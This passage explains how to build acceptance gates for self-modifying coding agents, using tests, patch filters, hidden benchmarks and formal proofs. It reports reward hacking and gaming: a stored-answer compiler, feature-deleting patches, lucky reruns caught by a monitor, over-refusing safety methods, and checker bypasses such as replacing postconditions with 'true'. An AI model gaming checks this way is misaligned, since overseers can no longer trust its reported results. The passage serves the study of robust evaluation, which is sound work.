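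This makes properties attractive for gates. Ordinary tests reveal the expected outputs, but an agent that reads a property learns only the requirement, as long as the gate draws new, unpredictable inputs each time. Incorrect code can still pass if the property leaves room for it, as the average does with the two relations. In compiler testing, a common relation is that two equivalent source programs must behave the same once compiled. Renaming the variables in each test program would probably have exposed the "compiler" in *SpecBench* that only looked up stored answers.

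Writing good properties is harder than writing examples. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, reports that language models often write properties that are trivial, such as a check that the output has the right type, or false for the function being tested. Trivial properties add nothing to a gate, and false ones make it reject good edits.

The simplest general property is that a program should not crash. *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023) checks for this within the repair loop. One process adds plausible patches to a pool while another generates inputs and removes any patch that crashes on them. Opad, an earlier tool that Wu and colleagues include in their audit, checks for crashes and memory errors and rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches (75%). Yet adding Opad to the repair tool SPR led to only one more correctly repaired bug. Rejecting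 a wrong patch helps only if the search can then find a correct one, as GenProg's reruns with better tests also showed. The patch is also not always the cause of a crash, as one valid patch crashed because of an unrelated bug already in the program.

### Filters for plausible patches

A filter tries to judge a plausible patch without a reliable expected output. Xiong and colleagues based theirs on how a patch changes test runs. A correct patch should change the run of a test that used to fail, but have little effect on the run of a test that used to pass. An early return like the one jKali inserted into the pie-chart method is a warning sign because it would cut short many runs that had worked. The filter also generates new test inputs. It estimates whether the original program handles each input correctly by comparing the resulting run with those of the existing tests, then checks how much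 the patch changes that run.

In the original experiment, this filter rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and kept all 29 correct ones. In the same paper, it also rejected 16 of 194 fixes by developers, partly because a good fix sometimes restructures the code. In a later reassessment on other patches, it rejected 210 of 493 wrong patches and 3 of 10 correct ones. Wu and colleagues cite a study of ten repair tools in which adding this filter reduced the number of cases with a correct patch ranked first from 176 to 127, whereas a newer filter, PRISM, raised it to 185.

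Other filters learn from labelled patches. *ComPass* reports 88.35% accuracy, 87.50% precision and 88.69% recall on 2,274 patches. Those three figures imply that about half of the patches were correct and that the classifier judged about 88% of each class correctly. Real repair tools rarely produce such an even mix. If a share *c* of the patches are correct, and a filter keeps a share *k* of the correct ones and rejects a share *r* of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted patches that are correct (the precision) is

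kc / (kc + (1 − r)(1 − c)).

The table applies this formula to the rates from *ComPass* and those of two filters from a recent comparison. LLM4PatchCorrect, a language-model classifier, kept 45% of correct patches and rejected 87% of wrong ones. Invalidator, which analyses how the patched program runs, kept 92% of correct patches and rejected 35% of wrong ones.

| Wrong patches before filtering | Precision at *ComPass* rates | Precision of LLM4PatchCorrect | Precision of Invalidator |
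|---|---|---|---|
| 11%, the earlier estimate for coding agents | 98% | 97% | 92% |
| 50%, about the mix in *ComPass* | 88% | 78% | 59% |
| 84%, ten traditional repair tools | 58% | 40% | 21% |
| 96%, the repair tool PraPR | 24% | 13% | 6% |

The same filter can look excellent or nearly useless depending on the patches it receives. A filter with high precision can also reject many good patches. In the first row, LLM4PatchCorrect would accept about 41 of every 100 patches, only one or two of them wrong, but it would reject 49 of the 89 good ones.

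Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) tested six patch filters in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*. To get the mix of right and wrong patches that a developer would meet, they used two collections in which every repair tool had run under the same conditions. One had 819 patches from ten traditional tools, and the other had 170 from RepairLLaMA, a language model trained for repair. They left one filter out of the main comparison because it crashed on about half of the patches in the larger collection.

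No filter was good at both keeping correct patches and rejecting wrong ones. Invalidator rejected few correct patches but took about three minutes per patch. LLM4PatchCorrect took about eight seconds per patch but rejected every correct patch for 21 of the 45 bugs that had one. On RepairLLaMA's patches, no filter's verdicts correlated with the true labels significantly better than chance. One filter, which judges patches partly by how natural the code looks, rejected 49% of the traditional tools' wrong patches but only 23% of RepairLLaMA's. Williams and colleagues suggest that code from language models looks more natural even when it is wrong.

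They also compared the filters with a developer who picks patches at random. Suppose a bug has ten patches, two of them correct. The developer would have to read eight to have at least a 95% chance of finding a correct one. With a filter that kept both correct patches and three wrong ones, the developer would have to read at most four. By this measure, random picking matched or beat the filters on 71% to 96% of the 45 bugs, depending on the filter.

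That result somewhat understates the filters' usefulness. For 16 of the 45 bugs, every patch was correct, so a filter could do no better than random picking. Without those bugs, the range is 55% to 93%. The comparison also assumes that a developer who uses a filter reads all the remaining wrong patches first, while one who picks at random needs only a 95% chance of success. Still, the filters would save most developers little work, because the typical bug had so few patches that reading two or three was enough.

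When a filter is used as an acceptance gate, nobody reviews the patches it keeps, so its error rates matter more than the amount of review it saves. These studies measured those rates on patches that nobody had selected to fool the filter. But a self-modifying agent that keeps whatever passes will tend to find incorrect patches that the filter accepts, as it does with a test suite.

### What has to be independent

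A second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Wu and colleagues examined 33 studies and benchmarks of patch correctness and proposed that researchers record five things about every verdict. The examples in the last column come from work described in this and earlier sections.

| Evidence to record | Details | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and exposure of the tests | Who wrote them and when, and what the agent saw of the tests and results | An agent stored the answers to a C compiler's visible tests |
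| Behaviour covered | Which features and kinds of input | The password test tried only text |
| Source of expected outputs | A person, a reference program or a model, and its links to the author of the patch | EvoSuite recorded the faulty program's output |
| Integrity of the run | Versions, skipped tests, crashes and time limits | GenProg's patched PHP interpreter ran its own tests |
| Final judgement | Who decided, by what rule, and which cases remain open | Researchers could not decide 51 of 77 patches flagged by PatchDiff |

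Wu and colleagues argue against replacing this record with a single label such as "independently validated". A test that the agent has never seen may still come from the model that wrote the patch and reflect the same misreading of the task. A test by a human developer may have been in the model's training data. Using a differently named model offers weak protection, because two models can learn from similar data and make the same assumptions. People with no connection to a patch may also disagree about it. When 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgements per patch, the judgements were unanimous for only 118.

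Whether an agent can see test results also matters, even if the tests come from elsewhere. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment on 449 tasks in which two models revised their patches using generated tests, and the patches were then evaluated on the benchmark's hidden tests.

| Model | Stage | Passed the generated tests | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
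| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision helped: each model ended with eight or nine more patches that passed both sets of tests. But each also ended with 13 or 14 more that passed only the tests it had used, so most of the apparent improvement was false. These results come from older models and a single revision method, so newer agents may do better.

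The audit did not measure how consistently different people would classify the same study, and it did not test whether keeping such records leads to better decisions.

### Several benchmarks and one kept hidden

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project in Anthropic's Fellows programme, tested several of these separations together in a larger experiment. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten faults out of small open models. The faults included deception, telling users what they want to hear, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The agents changed other models rather than themselves, but they proposed changes, saw scores and tried again, as a self-modifying agent does.

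For each fault, five agents worked for up to 48 hours. Training with each method they proposed was limited to about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents saw the scores but not the test questions. Another benchmark stayed hidden, and the agents' instructions never mentioned it.

The main score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of possible improvement a method achieved, so a method could not win by exploiting one benchmark and neglecting another. A method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 0.

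For all ten faults, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so it was no longer an unseen test for those methods. Their final test was Petri, an automated audit in which one model converses with another and tries to provoke the fault. The chosen methods reduced the faulty behaviour for almost every fault and conversation length.

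Having several benchmarks seems to have been essential. One team of agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and on a third it made the model worse (−11.9%). Three more teams each optimised one jailbreak benchmark, and on average their gains did not carry over either. Some of their methods scored well by making the model refuse almost everything, including harmless requests, much as GenProg "fixed" bugs by deleting features. A separate check for excessive refusals caught these methods.

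The check on general ability was much looser. It rejected a method only if the trained model's whole confidence interval on some ability test was below the original model's. On a test of following instructions, that required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten chosen methods passed, but scores on that test fell for all ten, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single drop was conclusive, but if the methods had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times, so the training probably harmed this ability.

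Late gains on the visible score may also have done little to improve safety. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on Petri, where lower is safer. A method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winner did no better at 5.7. The pattern was similar for prompt injection, where the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each fault, so they leave open whether the improvement really levels off.

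A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods as cheating. In 26 of them, an agent reran the same method hoping to score higher by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three, and no other flagged method did. None of the methods the researchers reported was among the 39.

The final test was only partly independent by the audit's standards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the Petri conversations, so the judge came from the same family as the agents. For two faults, the hidden benchmark was a different part of a visible one, such as new games from the same set. The agents could also search the web, where most of these benchmarks are public, but a second model read the agents' code and rejected methods that used benchmark data.

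In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The resulting model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released version. This time the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so the result is weaker evidence of a general improvement than the Petri results for the small models.

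## Formal specifications and proofs as the gate

The gates described so far test a change by running it on some inputs. Formal verification instead requires a proof that the program meets a formal specification on every valid input. A formal specification is written in logic and usually has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines how the output must relate to the input. A program called a verifier or proof checker then checks the proof.

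### From examples to every input

A loop can run any number of times, so a proof about it needs an invariant, a statement that stays true from one pass to the next. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that reverses the digits of a number. Ignoring negative numbers and overflow, the function repeatedly moves the last digit of *cur* to the end of *res*. For 123, the pair (*cur*, *res*) starts at (123, 0) and becomes (12, 3), (1, 32) and finally (0, 321). The invariant is that continuing the reversal from the current pair gives the right answer. This is true at the start, each pass keeps it true, and once *cur* is 0, *res* must be the answer.

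Using a proof as the gate prevents overfitting to examples. A table of stored answers is wrong on inputs outside the table, so no valid proof exists for it, even if the agent has read the whole specification. If the checker works correctly, a program that violates the specification can't pass, even after ten million attempts.

With a formal specification, the risk lies in what the specification omits. GenProg's broken sorting program, which always returned an empty list, would pass if the specification required only that the output be in order. The table shows what a wrong program could return for the input [3, 1, 3] under increasingly strict specifications.

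| Specification | Wrong output that it allows |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [] |
| In order, and as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, with the same set of values | [1, 3] |
| In order, and a rearrangement of the input | None |

For lists of numbers, the last specification leaves exactly one possible output, [1, 3, 3] in this case. But if the program sorts customers by city, the specification allows customers from the same city to come out in any order, so a search for faster code could change their order and still produce a valid proof. The specification also doesn't limit how long the program takes.

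### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, applied proof to self-modification itself. The machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a proof searcher, and can rewrite any part of either. It carries out a rewrite only after proving that switching to the new code gives higher expected utility than keeping the current code. Besides standard mathematics and probability theory, the proofs rely on axioms that describe:

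- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's state;
- what each instruction costs and which inputs count as reward;
- how the environment may respond, at least as a set of possible probability distributions;
- the machine's initial state, including the code of the proof searcher;
- the utility function, typically the expected total of future rewards.

If the machine keeps its current code, it continues searching for other rewrites. A proof that it should switch therefore shows that the rewrite is better than waiting for a different one, which is why Schmidhuber calls such rewrites globally optimal. They are optimal only relative to the axioms and the utility function. The machine evaluates even a change to its utility function by the old one, so a mistake in the original goal can persist through any number of proved improvements. Mistakes in the other axioms also matter. Schmidhuber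 notes that all physical hardware is error-prone, and that a realistic version would have to prove statements that hold only with some probability.

The machine also misses some useful changes. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine could not find every good rewrite even with unlimited computing power. Limits on time and memory cause it to miss more.

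For a coding agent, missing axioms are probably a bigger obstacle than incompleteness. Nobody has axioms that describe how a language model responds to a new tool, so Schmidhuber's machine could not have proved that the Darwin Gödel Machine's string-replacement tool would help.

### Trusting a successor

An agent that requires proofs has trouble approving a successor that reasons as it does. Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers replacing itself with a faster agent that follows the same rule. It can't work through all the successor's future proofs in advance, so it needs a general reason to trust them. For every action *a*, it has to prove in T that

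if T proves that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe.

Löb's theorem rules this out, because T can prove this statement for an action only if T also proves that the action is safe. Proving it for every action would therefore mean proving every action safe, including the dangerous ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* explains that a "tiling" agent creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

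The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But each generation then has to use a weaker system than the last.

Schmidhuber argues that a proof in favour of one rewrite also covers all the later rewrites that follow from it. This is true if the machine finds such a proof, but his theorem does not guarantee that one exists. His example of an easy case is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. Even there, the machine must show that finding proofs sooner will lead to better rewrites, which seems to require the kind of trust that Löb's theorem makes hard to justify.

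One reply is to let the agent accept any successor that provably acts only on proofs in T, without having to prove that T itself is sound. The designers would then be assuming that T is sound, and no successor could move to a better logic.

Another reply is to stop requiring certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. These results concern idealised agents, and turning them into a gate for a coding harness would take much more work.

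A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Seeking collaborators* asks whether the problem becomes easier if one level of the system stays fixed. Current harness experiments usually have such a level, an evaluator that the agent can't edit. People have already decided to trust the evaluator, so the agent never has to prove that it is trustworthy. The Löbian obstacle therefore matters mainly for agents that can replace their own gate.

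### Where verified systems failed

People who trust a verifier can still be wrong about what it guarantees. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) report finding 16 bugs in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, during a search of more than eight months. These systems keep copies of data consistent across several computers.

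| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that one read would return a client's whole request, and crashed when it got only part |
| Specifications | 2 | An assertion repeated the condition just before it, so it was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
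| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The proofs seem to have worked where they applied. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in a one-year sample of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Those systems were much larger than the verified ones and had many more users to find faults, so the bug counts for the two groups are not directly comparable.

The other specification bug is the most relevant to self-modification. Clients may resend a request if the network loses a reply, so IronFleet's server recognised duplicates and did not carry out the same request twice. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied, reasonably, that their definition of correctness did not include this feature. But if an agent deleted the feature, a gate using that specification would accept the change.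 Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that finds such gaps by disabling pieces of code and rerunning the verifier, which is mutation testing applied to a specification.

Code that AI wrote and proved correct has failed in similar places. In 2026, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a researcher had Claude test lean-zip with about 106 million automatically generated inputs. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code but exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which all Lean programs rely on, and a crash in an archive parser that nobody had verified.

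The main theorem about lean-zip, as de Moura (2026) presents it in *Lean*, is that compressing and then decompressing any input under a gigabyte returns the original. This is a weak specification on its own, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The developers also ran zlib's existing tests, which can catch failures that the theorem allows.

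Even the proof checker can be wrong. In July 2026 the release notes for Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug in the kernel, the part that checks proofs. A malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. An independent checker did not have the same bug, but a proof could be written to exploit a different bug in each. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* adds that the bug could be reached only by sending definitions directly to the kernel, and that the developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report. A gate can reduce this risk by accepting only ordinary proofs, but an agent that searches for anything the checker accepts is more likely than a human mathematician to find such a flaw.

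### Proofs are now easier to produce than specifications

Until recently, language models had trouble producing the proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write both a program and a proof from a formal specification. At least one model succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in much of each proof, while Lean usually needs more of it written out.

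*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested code writing, specification writing and proof separately on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems and an adequate specification for 57.16%, but proved existing code correct for only 13.82%. It completed all three steps for 6.76%.

By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 could prove essentially all of these programs correct. Serbanuta and colleagues translated the problems into 1,325 Lean theorems, and the model proved all of them in about 35 hours for $1,792. It could submit each proof up to 40 times, while GPT-5.5 had one attempt in Verus. The extra attempts don't explain most of the difference, because Opus 5.5 passed the first official check on 71% of the theorems. It also solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs when the researchers used the benchmark's original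 Verus protocol.

The gate in this experiment allowed the agent to fill in only the proof, and the theorem and surrounding code had to remain identical byte for byte. The translation of the specifications was harder to check. Test suites confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translations. Reviewers found no errors in the translations they examined, but for 178 of the remaining 349, they examined only a sample of 40.

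Writing a specification from an ordinary description remains less reliable. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this task with 581 contest problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8%, and the other frontier models on 51% to 58%. In a simple example from the paper, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, but a faulty specification accepts any position where the number occurs. Language models used as judges missed 26% of the failures found by running the specifications on test cases. Newer models may do better, but the improvement in proofs does not guarantee it, because a proof checker gives exact feedback and nothing comparable can check whether a specification matches what a user meant.

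### Trivial programs with valid proofs

A model can satisfy a weak specification with very little work. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. Some models returned trivial programs for the weak specifications, and these programs were correct answers to the task as written. The researchers also had to block attempts to bypass the checker, such as replacing a postcondition with "true".

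In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show that a verifier's acceptance rate can be misleading. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating verified code. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a general statement of what counts as a correct result. The method's prompt contained no instruction to write one and instead used example results, which the verifier assumed to be true. The verifier still checked other properties, such as whether the programs always finish.

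A postcondition can also be too weak to be much use. In an example from the same paper, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 can be proved to meet this specification, yet it gives the wrong answer for [5, 3, 7]. Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests on two sets of Rust problems. If the tests and the translation to Rust were right, the specifications probably allowed wrong answers or excluded valid inputs.

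*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example with both faults. A method should swap the case of letters and leave other characters unchanged. The generated specification excludes valid inputs such as "+", and it requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a method that always returns "A" would satisfy it.

These failures usually come from missed conditions rather than attempts to cheat. *Re:Form* (2025) analyzed 115 failures by a small model trained to write verified code and found that 52.2% had weak specifications and only 3.5% had trivial ones. People miss conditions too. Xie and colleagues found 60 incomplete postconditions in specifications that experts had already reviewed. One, for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a list, accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

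They found these gaps by running the specifications on outputs known to be wrong. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used similar tests on specifications written by Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers gave the model the results for four faulty specifications, it corrected all four. Tests are therefore still useful with a proof gate, but for checking the specification.

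### What a proof can cover in an agent

Some properties of an agent are already precise enough for such a gate. For example, a file-access rule can list the folders an agent may read or change. clawdbytes' *When AI writes the software who verifies it* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services has verified Cedar, its engine for enforcing access policies. The proof covers how the engine applies a policy, but someone still has to write a policy that protects the right files.

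Checking that the test code is unchanged is even simpler, because it requires only a byte-by-byte comparison, not a proof. The comparison must cover everything that can affect the verdict, such as the test runner and the libraries it loads.

Interface contracts state what one part of a program may assume about another. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes a Google project that lets developers write such contracts for Rust code that bypasses the language's usual memory checks. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) prove that production cryptographic code is correct in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*. Cryptographic code suits formal methods because its algorithms already have mathematical definitions.

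A harness could use contracts in the same way. One contract might require that shortening the conversation never removes the user's request. That contract would have rejected the first harmful edit that GPT-5.6 Luna made to its own harness. Another might make a login tool refuse any account whose recorded owner is not the current user. If every version has to satisfy the same contract, small edits can't gradually weaken it. The login rule would still depend on accurate ownership records.

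Nobody can yet state in a provable form that an edit makes an agent better at fixing bugs, or that the agent will understand what a user wants. Both depend on how a language model responds to unfamiliar text, and the second also depends on intentions the user may never have written down. A gate can require proof that the edited code still satisfies its contracts, but it still needs tests to judge whether the edit is an improvement. Similarly, a verifier can prove that a safety rule remains in the model's prompt, but not that the model will follow it.
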